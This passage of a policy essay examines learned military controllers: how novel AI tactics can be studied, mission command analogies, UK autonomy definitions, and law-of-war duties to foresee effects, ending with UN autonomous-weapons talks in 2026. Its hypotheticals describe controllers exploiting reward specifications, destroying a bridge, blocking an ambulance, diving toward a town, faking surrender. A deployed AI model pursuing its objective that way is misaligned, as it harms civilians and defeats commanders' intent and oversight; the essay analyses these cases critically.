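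Chess provides a more direct test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by self-play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it helped another program choose moves and contained something absent from human games. They turned these patterns into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position where most players would capture with the rook on the h-file, AlphaZero withdrew its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board.

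All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions to example positions. They had to infer the ideas from the moves, with no written explanation. The sample was tiny, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Still, the experiment shows that experts can learn at least some of the ideas that a program discovered without human help.

These results support a compromise in which people study a trained policy's tactics before anyone relies on them. Pilots would watch recordings of the unusual fights, work out why each tactic succeeded, and have engineers test it in a second simulator and then in the air. If it still worked, they would add it to the list of tactics available to the controller. The pilots would not need to be able to fly the tactic themselves, and they could understand one like the outside turn without wanting to repeat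 it.

Finding the fights worth watching among millions is the difficult part. *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (Li and Castor, 2026), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tests prediction models for this purpose on simulated two-against-two fights flown by agents for DARPA's AIR programme. The models were trained on 53 features, such as speed, altitude and remaining missiles, to predict winners, tactical errors and novel game plans. One model correctly predicted the winner in 87.8% of fights after one minute. Predictions of novel plans are harder to score, because someone first has to decide what counts as novel. But a reviewer could start with the fights in which the side predicted to win after one minute lost.

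Go also differs from war in two ways that make the middle course look easier than it is. Lessons from KataGo apply in real games, but what pilots learn from an air combat simulator may not hold outside it. Professional Go players could also all study the same programs, so everyone's play improved and nobody gained a lasting lead. To keep a lead, an air force would have to keep its discoveries secret while teaching them to hundreds of its own people.

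### What surprise costs a teammate

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to explain why an unexpected move can help an agent in a contest but hurt it in a team. In the contest, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points. Because it has prepared for the worst, a mistake by the opponent can only help it, and when the human replies badly it gets 7. In the team game, both players get the same score. The agent chooses a path that will earn 8 if its partner makes the best choice, but the partner does something else and they get 1, the worst possible result.

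They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. The researchers then paired 60 people with agents trained in one of three ways: by self-play, with a population of other agents, or with a rough model of human play. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

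In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move round in one particular direction. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people yielded. Two aircraft in formation could not resolve a conflict by colliding until one yielded.

Some of this failure is specific to the methods of 2019, but it has persisted. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes trained agents that stopped making progress in the simplest kitchen when a person put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. More varied training partners help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi, trained to work with partners that follow different habits, was the only one of four agents to score higher with 25 users than an expert human partner did. But CoMeDi was among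 the methods that failed in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which paired agents with other agents in 100 unfamiliar kitchens. The researchers had more success when they varied the training partners and kitchens together, and they report that the resulting agent also coordinates better with people.

The problem is clearer in the card game Hanabi, because players have to interpret each other's actions. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and may give only a limited number of hints. Agents trained together can develop private codes. In one case, the hint "red" or "yellow" came to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a meaning no person would guess.

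Siu, Peña and colleagues collected the average scores in the table from earlier work for *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little.

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
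| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

All three look equally good when they play with copies of themselves, so a developer who used only that test couldn't tell which ones can work with an unfamiliar partner.

Siu and colleagues, who included US Air Force researchers, then had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot and trusted it more. An opaque partner may therefore have drawbacks that don't affect the score, at least over three games. A pilot who distrusts a drone, for example, may later keep it out of the way or switch it off.

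*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment from the same laboratory, had a less discouraging result. Its 241 participants rated some learned partners above rule-based ones, so learning does not by itself make an agent a bad teammate. Moves that looked like mistakes still reduced trust, even when there may have been a good reason for them. The researchers recommend either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves to the human beforehand. The second option is much the same as studying a tactic before using it.

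### One aircraft alone and a mixed formation

For a single uncrewed aircraft fighting far from friendly forces, the argument is reasonably good. The enemy's preparation matters, no teammate has to anticipate the aircraft's next turn, and if a strange manoeuvre fails, only one drone is lost. The weakest premise is that the tactic will work outside the simulator. The dogfight agents of 2020 had perfect information about their opponents, and the X-62A flights don't establish that any unfamiliar manoeuvre beats a familiar one. Even here, designers could get most of the benefit by studying the tactic before the aircraft uses it in combat, and would lose mainly the controller's chance to improvise.

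In a formation of drones and crewed fighters, surprise gives no larger advantage over the enemy, and the harm from surprising teammates can easily exceed it. Suppose a familiar attack by one drone and one pilot succeeds 70% of the time. A new attack succeeds 80% of the time if the pilot reads it correctly, but only 40% of the time if the pilot misreads it and ends up in the wrong place. The new attack is better only if the pilot misreads it less than a quarter of the time. That seems optimistic for a tactic the pilot has never seen, but it might be quite realistic after a briefing and a few weeks of practice together.

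People do get used to odd partners. Carroll and colleagues noticed that human players learned which routes the self-play agents kept taking and stayed out of the way. But learning this takes time and a policy that stays the same, and developers may have to keep retraining the policy to stay ahead of the enemy. Each retraining can make both the enemy's and the wingman's knowledge of it out of date.

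## Whether it is like giving a subordinate freedom of method

A company commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill by noon often doesn't know whether the platoon will go up the left side or the right. Armies accept and even encourage this. The argument is that if commanders can accept a lieutenant's choice of method, they can also accept a controller that reliably reaches its objective in a way nobody foresaw. This is a more modest argument than the case for valuing unforeseen tactics, and it is harder to dismiss because commanders would only have to extend a habit they already have.

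### What mission command requires

Armies use the term *mission command* for telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to choose how. The US Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces the idea to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who did not expect any plan to hold for long after the first encounter with the main enemy force. American regulations in 1905 already instructed officers to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". Commanders leave the method open because nobody at headquarters can know enough, or decide fast enough, to direct every part of a battle.

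One of the manual's examples comes from the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small parties attacked whatever enemy positions and communications lines they came across instead of trying to regroup, and the highest German estimates of their strength were ten times the true figure. No general had planned those attacks or could have predicted them, but they served the purpose of the drop, which was to protect the seaborne landings.

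According to the Centre for Army Leadership (2024), British Army leaders grant this freedom conditionally, "with a reason why and within a clear intent". Three of the American manual's seven principles matter most for the comparison with a controller.

*Shared understanding* begins with common doctrine and schooling. It allows orders to be short, and the US Army tells commanders to leave out anything the force commonly understands. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* describes *mutual trust* partly as commanders' confidence that subordinates will "sensibly interpret their intent", and says it can develop only through shared experience, training and testing. *Disciplined initiative* means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting to achieve what the commander wanted and reporting the change as soon as possible.

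A commander can let a subordinate choose the means and still expect to know them before the campaign begins, as Ulysses Grant did with William Sherman in April 1864. Grant described the work he wanted done against the Confederate army in Georgia and left Sherman free to do it in his own way. He also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent one six days later.

In practice, commanders don't always grant this much freedom. General Townsend, then head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Commanders may therefore tolerate less unpredictability from people than the doctrine suggests, which weakens the analogy a little.

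### The British definition of autonomy

British doctrine once described autonomous aircraft in much the same terms. Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and its overall activity would be predictable, though "individual actions may not be". An *automated* system followed predefined rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict its output.

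The wording goes back at least to Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). The note added that an autonomous system would need a human level of situational understanding and would "in effect, be self-aware". By that standard, it said, no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. Six years later the Ministry of Defence still thought that such weapons did not exist and were unlikely to exist in the near future.

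Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that the British definition's reference to intent set a very high and possibly unattainable bar. The definition also differed from those many other states used. The American one, for example, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, argued that the British definition seemed to cover only systems run by highly sophisticated future AI. A government using it could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was likely to build.

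A controller trained by reinforcement learning fits neither British category. Nobody wrote its rules in advance, so it isn't automated, and it doesn't understand intent, so it isn't autonomous. Like the autonomous aircraft in the definition, it achieves a fairly predictable result through unpredictable actions. But under the definition, the aircraft's overall activity seems to be predictable because it understands what the commander wants, whereas confidence in a learned policy comes from tests.

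The promise was doubtful even for the imagined aircraft. Both publications warn elsewhere that predictability is likely to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex.

The ministry has withdrawn both. The 2017 publication replaced the 2011 note, and on the web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), the Ministry of Defence now refers readers to *UK Air Power*. Current policy is mostly about human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the UK Government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons operating without such involvement or outside human responsibility.

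The standard for calling a system merely "autonomous" is now much lower than it was. techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), a notice from a trade association, quotes a ministry definition from February that covers anything able to sense, decide and act "with some degree of independent decision making". Many existing drones would qualify. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, provides for some future weapons that make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike, according to MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on a commercial aviation blog.

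The Ministry of Defence's rules for military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also use the idea of dependability, which is less demanding than understanding. Dependability is how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. Testers can at least try to measure that for a learned controller.

### "Keep this road closed until dawn"

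Suppose a captain gives this order to a lieutenant with 30 soldiers. The captain expects enemy reserves to use the road tonight, and the brigade will need it in the morning.

Suppose a learned controller has the same job, with four armed ground vehicles. Each training episode ended at dawn. The controller earned one point for every minute in which no vehicle got past the barrier. It lost 50 points for each of its own vehicles destroyed and 100 for leaving a zone 500 metres across.

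| Situation or option | Lieutenant | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing up the bridge that carries the road | Ruled out, because "until dawn" implies that someone needs the road afterwards | Not ruled out, and it secures every remaining point |
| Firing on the first car without warning, to frighten off the rest | Ruled out | Not ruled out, if it worked in the simulator |
| An ambulance arrives at 2 a.m. | Checks it, then lets it through or radios the captain | Blocks it, because letting it pass costs a point |
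| Enemy soldiers arrive on foot | Letting them pass is ruled out | May let them pass, because only vehicles count |
| Enemy trucks use a farm track just outside the zone | Moves to block the track, or reports it | Stays where it is, because leaving the zone costs 100 points |

Training doesn't strictly rule out any action. It makes some actions rare because they lost points, and others rare because they never earned any. An eight-hour night is worth 480 points. If guarding the barrier normally earns 470, destroying the bridge in the first minute earns about ten more. That difference is enough for training to favour destroying the bridge, if the simulator lets the controller do it.

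The captain didn't mention the bridge to the lieutenant either, or mention ambulances, or say that the order was about the enemy and not about traffic. The lieutenant filled all of this in from training, the wider plan and ordinary decency. An order written as the manual recommends leaves out everything commonly understood, so it would make a very poor reward function.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The controller treats the edge of its zone almost as a prohibition, although the captain would expect any sensible subordinate to cross it. Its designers could add terms for bridges, ambulances and farm tracks once they thought of them. A hybrid agent that used a language model to read the order might well identify ambulances as important, but that would help only if the part controlling the vehicles acted on this information.

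Lieutenants also misread orders. A frightened one might turn the ambulance away in case it carried a bomb. But the captain has stood at roadblocks too, so can imagine that mistake and might send an experienced sergeant along to prevent it. Commanders predict what subordinates will do partly by asking themselves what they would do if they were tired and 24. That question is little use for predicting a controller, because its mistakes needn't resemble any the captain has been tempted to make.

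### Asking, refusing and being punished

A lieutenant who sees that an order no longer makes sense can ask about it. The US Army expects subordinates to contact their commander before departing from a plan if there is time, and to say what they intend to do so that the commander can forbid it. British doctrine treats challenge from subordinates as essential to mission command.

Engineers can build some of this into a controller. It could display its planned route and wait for approval, or request help when its sensor readings look unlike those in training. Making it request help at the right moment is much harder. The lieutenant radios about the ambulance after noticing that following the order's exact words would no longer serve its purpose. The controller was trained on only one statement of the objective, so it has nothing to compare that statement with, and blocking the ambulance registers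 as an ordinary success.

The same difficulty applies to refusal. A designer can program a controller not to fire in listed circumstances, but a soldier can refuse an order in circumstances that nobody thought to list.

Pilots can partly explain a tactic by working out from recordings why it succeeded, but they do this afterwards and cannot question the policy about why it used that tactic.

The threat of a court martial deters a lieutenant from misconduct, and the trial holds someone to account if it happens anyway. A penalty in the reward function has a similar deterrent effect on a controller, but only for acts that a designer listed, while the lieutenant knows that serious misconduct will end a career even if no rule lists it. Nothing done to a controller holds it to account. Engineers can retrain or scrap it, but the people who deployed it still have to answer for what it did.

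### Where the controller compares well

Testers can run a controller through the same night 10,000 times. If it never makes a serious error, its true error rate in those conditions is probably below about one in 3,300. They can also replay a night that went badly, changing one detail at a time. Nobody can do this with a lieutenant, who would remember the first attempt. A captain who has watched a lieutenant complete twelve exercises without a serious error cannot conclude from that alone that the lieutenant's true error rate is below one in five.

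But captains have also known many officers with the same schooling, and have been lieutenants themselves, so they have some idea how a lieutenant will act in situations that no exercise covered. The 10,000 simulated nights provide no such evidence about the controller. If the simulator contained no ambulances, for example, the tests don't show how the controller would respond to one.

A controller also does not panic or take revenge. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence cited My Lai, where American troops killed several hundred unarmed villagers in 1968, and noted that anger could not drive a robot to such an act. In theory, it wrote, autonomy should therefore make warfare more ethical and legal. This is a serious point, and anyone comparing controllers with soldiers should consider real, tired soldiers rather than ideal ones. But blowing up the bridge requires no anger, and the Ministry also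 wrote that a robot has "no sense of ends, ways and means". At My Lai, some soldiers refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers.

The remaining reply is that controllers may vary less than people. Two lieutenants will handle the same roadblock differently, but two copies of a deterministic policy will act identically if given identical observations. This makes a controller easier to learn about, but its copies can also make the same error at the same time. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that AI systems make mistakes "in a much higher range than humans", and copying is one way this could happen.

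Suppose there is a 1% chance of a serious error on each of 100 roads on any night. With 100 lieutenants who err independently, there will be an average of one error a night, and more than five only about once in 2,000 nights. With 100 copies of one policy, all triggered by the same unusual condition, there may be no errors for 99 nights and 100 errors on the next. The average is the same, but a commander can prepare for the first pattern much more easily.

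### How much freedom a controller should get

The analogy shows that unpredictable means are not objectionable in themselves. An army that demanded to know every manoeuvre in advance would have to abandon mission command. A critic of learned controllers therefore needs an objection beyond the unpredictability of their means.

Mission command has always given some subordinates more freedom than others. The US Army tells commanders to decide how much control to keep by weighing the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and the levels of training, trust and shared understanding. British commanders are supposed to judge which subordinates will do well with fewer constraints and which need closer direction. By these standards, a well-tested controller scores highly on competence at its task but very low on shared understanding. Its freedom should therefore depend on how much the order leaves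 unstated.

An order to intercept a drone over empty sea includes nearly everything the commander wants. Letting the interceptor choose its own turns is much like letting a pilot choose them, and may need less trust. The roadblock order leaves out most of what the captain wants. Success at tasks like interception is therefore weak evidence for granting freedom in tasks like the roadblock, even if the same company built both controllers and both have excellent test records.

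The analogy also does not justify shifting responsibility to the controller. Under mission command, commanders delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, though what the law requires them to foresee is a separate question. When the subordinate is a lieutenant, at least a second person has had to judge whether to destroy the bridge.

A captain who had to let a very capable stranger choose the road, with no shared training and no radio, would probably write a much longer order or stay to watch.

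## What the law of war requires to be foreseen

Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, but the law of war does not expect them to foresee everything. Most of the rules about what they must foresee are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, France, Russia and China are parties to it, but the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Turkey and Iran are not.

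Those six countries still have to follow customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of states' consistent practice, which includes most of the Protocol's rules on attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether it also includes the duty to review new weapons. On 4 September 2026, at the end of UN talks on autonomous weapons, Turkey's delegate said that Turkey would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, according to a UN transcript. The delegate also said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as settled custom.

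### Which rules concern results and which concern methods

In the law of war, "means" of warfare are weapons and "methods" are ways of using them. The manoeuvres and tactics a controller uses to reach its end are therefore legally methods.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. Article 51 of the Protocol also bans *indiscriminate* attacks, including those that use "a method or means of combat the effects of which cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires. Under the rule of *proportionality*, an attack is unlawful if it "may be expected to" cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

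Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to take feasible *precautions* "in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*, which means inviting the adversary to rely on the law's protections while intending to betray that trust. Under Article 36, a state that develops or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

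| Rule | Results, methods or both? | What someone has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Mostly results | Who or what the attack will be aimed at |
| Ban on effects that cannot be limited | Both, since it bans methods because of their effects | Whether the effects will stay within limits |
| Proportionality | Results | The likely harm to civilians |
| Precautions | Both | The likely harm from each available method |
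| Perfidy | Both, since it bans one kind of deception if it leads to death, injury or capture | That the enemy will rely on a false claim to protection |
| Legal review | Both | Whether normal use would break any other rule |

### Effects and flight paths

On a lenient reading of these rules, a commander has to foresee what an attack will do to civilians and other protected people, but not the path the weapon will take. Artillery supports this view. A gunner knows that about half the shells will land within a certain distance of the aim point, but not where the next one will land. This uncertainty doesn't make artillery unlawful, provided the pattern is tight enough for the target and its surroundings. A commander could treat a learned controller the same way, without knowing which of ten manoeuvres it will choose.

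The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions and is critical of autonomous weapons, similarly warns that users will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where" (ICRC, 2026). All four uncertainties are about the result, not how the weapon achieves it.

On a strict reading, the law regulates some methods in themselves. Perfidy, for example, is unlawful even when no civilians are at risk. Article 57 also requires a choice between methods, which nobody can make without knowing what the methods are. Suppose a controller can attack a radar from the north or the south with equal success, but a miss from the south would hit houses. An officer planning the attack by hand would have to choose the north. If the officer leaves the direction to the policy, and the reward function did not account for houses, then nobody has compared the risk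 to civilians from each direction.

A defender of the lenient reading could reply that the officer chose a method by choosing this controller for this target. That reply is reasonable if the officer knows how the controller usually attacks and what tends to happen when it misses, but it is less convincing if nobody has checked. Britain and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Running a controller through 10,000 simulated attacks and checking where the misses land is practicable, so an air force that skipped this step would have trouble claiming that it took all feasible precautions.

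The lenient reading seems right about most flight paths. The law of war does not regulate whether a jet turns left or right over empty sea. But this reading can make foresight sound easier than it is, because forecasting effects often requires knowing the tactics.

### A missile led towards a town

Suppose engineers train an uncrewed jet to survive missile attacks. It earns a reward for every missile that misses, wherever the missile lands. In the simulator, radar-guided missiles lose their target more often among reflections from buildings, so the jet learns to dive towards the nearest town, and some of the missiles it evades hit the town.

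The dive is probably not an attack, because Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and dodging a missile is not one. The bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks therefore don't apply to it directly. But Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and reasonable precautions in air operations. If the town belongs to the jet's own side, Article 58 also requires that side to protect the town's people from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible. The enemy also had to consider where its missile might land, but that does not release the jet's operators from their own duties.

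What the operators could have foreseen depends on whether they knew about the dive. Suppose the jet dives towards the town in 12% of its evasions, and a quarter of the missiles it evades that way hit the town. Then 3% of all missiles hit the town. If the enemy fires 20, the chance that at least one hits the town is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. A commander with these figures can foresee the danger without knowing which way the jet will turn next, and the lenient reading requires only that the danger be foreseeable.

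A commander who knew only about the textbook manoeuvres might expect one missile in 1,000 to hit the town. The commander would then estimate a 2% chance of at least one hit from 20 missiles, which is less than a twentieth of the true figure. Even though the commander was trying to predict only the effects, a tactic that nobody had noticed would have made the prediction badly wrong. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem either. The X-62A's agents, for example, dodged missiles that existed only in software, and a test of that kind doesn't show where a missile would have landed unless someone programs it to.

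The case becomes worse if the simulator's enemy pilots follow the law carefully and hold their fire when the jet is above houses, because the jet may then learn to stay there. Article 51 forbids using the presence of civilians to make an area immune from attack, "in particular in attempts to shield military objectives". At first nobody has attempted to shield the jet. But if officers see the recordings, understand why the jet survives so well and keep sending it out, it becomes much harder to argue that they aren't using the townspeople as a shield.

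### A decoy that appears to surrender

Article 37 lists decoys, camouflage and false information as lawful ruses of war, which mislead the enemy about facts such as where a force is or how strong it is. It gives pretending to surrender as an example of perfidy, which misleads the enemy about whether the law protects someone.

Suppose two armed drones train together against simulated crewed fighters that never fire on an aircraft that seems to be surrendering. One drone learns to fly slowly and level with its wheels down. The fighters come alongside to escort it, and the other drone shoots them down. (Pilots have sometimes treated lowered wheels as a sign of surrender, although there is no universally accepted signal.)

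In a real war, this could meet most of the definition of perfidy, because a pilot would die after holding fire in the belief that the law required it. However, Article 37 protects people, so it would not cover an uncrewed fighter deceived in the same way. The enemy pilot might also know that the drone had no crew, and surrender protects only a crew. But a pilot who could not tell from a distance whether anyone was aboard would have good reason to hold fire.

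A drone that trails smoke and spins as if out of control is probably a lawful ruse, because the law protects people who have bailed out of an aircraft but does not generally protect a damaged aircraft that may still be able to fight. A false distress call would be harder to defend. A manual on air and missile warfare, completed by legal experts at Harvard University in 2009, treats improper use of distress signals as unlawful, whether or not it is perfidious.

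The definition of perfidy also requires "intent to betray", and that intent has to belong to a person. The drones have learned only that slow, level flight with lowered wheels leads to reward, and training gave them no concept of legal protection. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks, also puts the obligations of the law of war on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

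The designers are one possibility. They rewarded kills and programmed the simulated enemy to respect surrender, and a careful reader of those two rules might have predicted the trick, as with Falco's head-on attack. But failing to predict it is carelessness, not intent. A tester who recognises the fake surrender and leaves it in is in a worse position, and so is a commander who then sends the drones to fight. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew that the drones did this in most fights would probably meet that test. If they did it in one fight in 500, lawyers could dispute whether the commander met it.

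The first fake surrender would therefore probably not be perfidy if nobody knew about it beforehand. It would still do the damage the rule is meant to prevent, because enemy pilots who had seen it would be slower to accept a real surrender. This is the best argument for the strict reading. A force that only forecast civilian casualties would not have looked for the trick, because it can work with no civilians nearby.

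### Whether an unforeseen tactic is a new method

Suppose government lawyers review and approve the evading jet in March, and in June it dives towards a town for the first time. If the dive is a new method of warfare, the March approval did not cover it, and Article 36 may require another review.

Some respected legal works support that conclusion. The commentary to the Harvard manual counts specific tactics, such as high-altitude bombing, as methods. The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, which a group of experts led by Michael Schmitt wrote, defines methods as "tactics, techniques, and procedures". Under the ICRC's 2006 guide, legal reviews cover the tactics a force plans to use with a weapon, as well as weapons modified after an earlier review.

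Other authorities suggest a narrower duty. According to the official record of the 1970s negotiations, reviewers should consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer and author of a leading textbook on weapons law, also judges a weapon by the use it was designed for. On this view, if lawyers have approved a jet that evades missiles, another way of evading them is not a new method, just as a pilot's new manoeuvre would not be. Even the Tallinn experts would require a fresh review only after a significant change.

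None of these authorities was writing about trained policies, and both positions are hard to apply to such policies. A tactic nobody expected can hardly have been part of the expected use the reviewers approved. But a learned controller can produce more variations than any ministry's lawyers could review individually.

A paragraph in the December 2025 draft from the UN talks called for reviews of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By 3 September 2026, the United States could not accept the latest version of the paragraph and Russia wanted to delete it as redundant, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session. Earlier that week, Ukraine had defended the paragraph as an important safeguard, another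 UN transcript shows. Britain preferred to call the relevant changes "material", because lawyers who conduct reviews already use that word. It also pointed out that, under the draft, lawyers would check whether the modification was lawful, when they should check whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully.

These proposals would not settle the case of the jet, because neither the jet nor its network was modified between March and June. Only people's knowledge of it changed. The dive also has nothing to do with identifying, selecting or engaging a target, so the draft's wording would cover it only through its effects. Brazil's delegate recalled another possible formula, which would refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. That describes the case better, since operators who know about the dive can no longer send the jet near towns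 as if it were harmless there. But the formula would still have to cover changes in what people know as well as changes in the machine.

The word "adoption" in Article 36 may offer a workable answer. A state adopts a tactic, in a fairly ordinary sense, when its officers see it in the recordings and decide to keep using the controller, not when the controller first produces it. The officers could limit legal review to tactics that might affect protected people or that resemble a forbidden deception. The dive and the fake surrender would need review, but the odd outside turn that the X-62A flew would not. If pilots were already studying a controller's tactics before anyone relied on them, a lawyer could join the pilots.

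Networks of weapons and sensors make it harder even to decide what reviewers should review. The final report of the UN talks describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". Legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that such a combination can change with circumstances, so it may not be possible to identify its parts in advance. Equipment that is not a weapon might need a review because it could contribute to an attack. If a learned controller discovered a way to use a distant weather radar, both its method and the weapon system would arguably be new.

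### How policy texts word predictability

Policy documents often require autonomous weapons to be "predictable" without saying whether this applies to their effects or their behaviour. Britain's delegate told the UN talks that the word has no distinct legal meaning, so it matters which of the two a requirement covers.

The ICRC's May 2021 position (reprinted in ICRC 2022) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because this wording refers to effects, a controller with surprising tactics could satisfy it if its users knew what those tactics would do to people and property. However, it is hard to explain an effect without some idea of how the weapon produced it.

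The ICRC still holds this position and has since added to it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out its legal views at greater length. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last round of the UN talks, endorses two draft paragraphs, one on effects and one on how the weapon functions. In the ICRC's view, the two together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

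US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires tests to ensure that systems "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This covers behaviour, but only in general terms. If a jet survives missiles in an unexpected way, whether it functioned as anticipated depends on whether the testers had anticipated survival or particular manoeuvres. The original 2012 directive required systems to complete engagements within a time that matched the commander's intentions. The January 2023 revision added the geographic area and other operational constraints, which brings the directive closer to regulating where a weapon goes, but it still doesn't require anyone to predict the route.

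The clearest treatment is in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, in 2020. Holland Michel distinguishes technical predictability, or how consistently a system performs a task compared with its past performance, from operational predictability, or how far its "individual actions can be anticipated". Every autonomous system is somewhat operationally unpredictable, even when it works properly and people can anticipate the outcome, which is almost exactly the combination of a predictable end and unpredictable means. But the study is a guide for policymakers and sets no legal standard.

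| Text | Operative words | Predictable effects or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, 2021 | Effects "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | Effects |
| US directive, revised 2023 | "Function as anticipated" | Both, with behaviour left general |
| UNIDIR study, 2020 | "Individual actions can be anticipated" | Distinguishes them and demands neither |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Effects |
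| UN draft, July 2026, as the ICRC describes it | Targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable", added to the ban on unforeseeable effects | Both, but only targeting behaviour |
| UN mandate, November 2026 | "To elaborate by consensus" | Neither |

The UN wording changed the most. It was negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft did not contain the word "predictable", but by July 2026 a new paragraph required the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable. That requirement would still not cover most unforeseen tactics. It might cover the fake surrender, as part of an engagement, but not the dive towards the town.

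On 3 September, the United States said it would prefer to delete the paragraph, and Israel agreed. Turkey objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that nobody could guarantee it for a human operator either. Pakistan replied that a system has to be predictable for people to anticipate its behaviour and effects, but that it was not seeking absolute predictability. Switzerland's delegate wondered how a force could assess collateral damage if it could not predict the effects of its weapon. The missile case supports Pakistan up to a point, because the commander needed to know that the dive happened and how often, but not when the jet would do it.

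The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, later said that the report's measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons can be understood. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

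When the treaty's members met in November, most of them wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but Russia objected, and on 21 November they settled for a weaker one. Under it, countries are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The mandate sets no standard of predictability, so the delegations that disagreed about the word in September will probably have to argue about it again. Because the instrument requires consensus, any one of them can block it.

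## Limiting the means a controller may use

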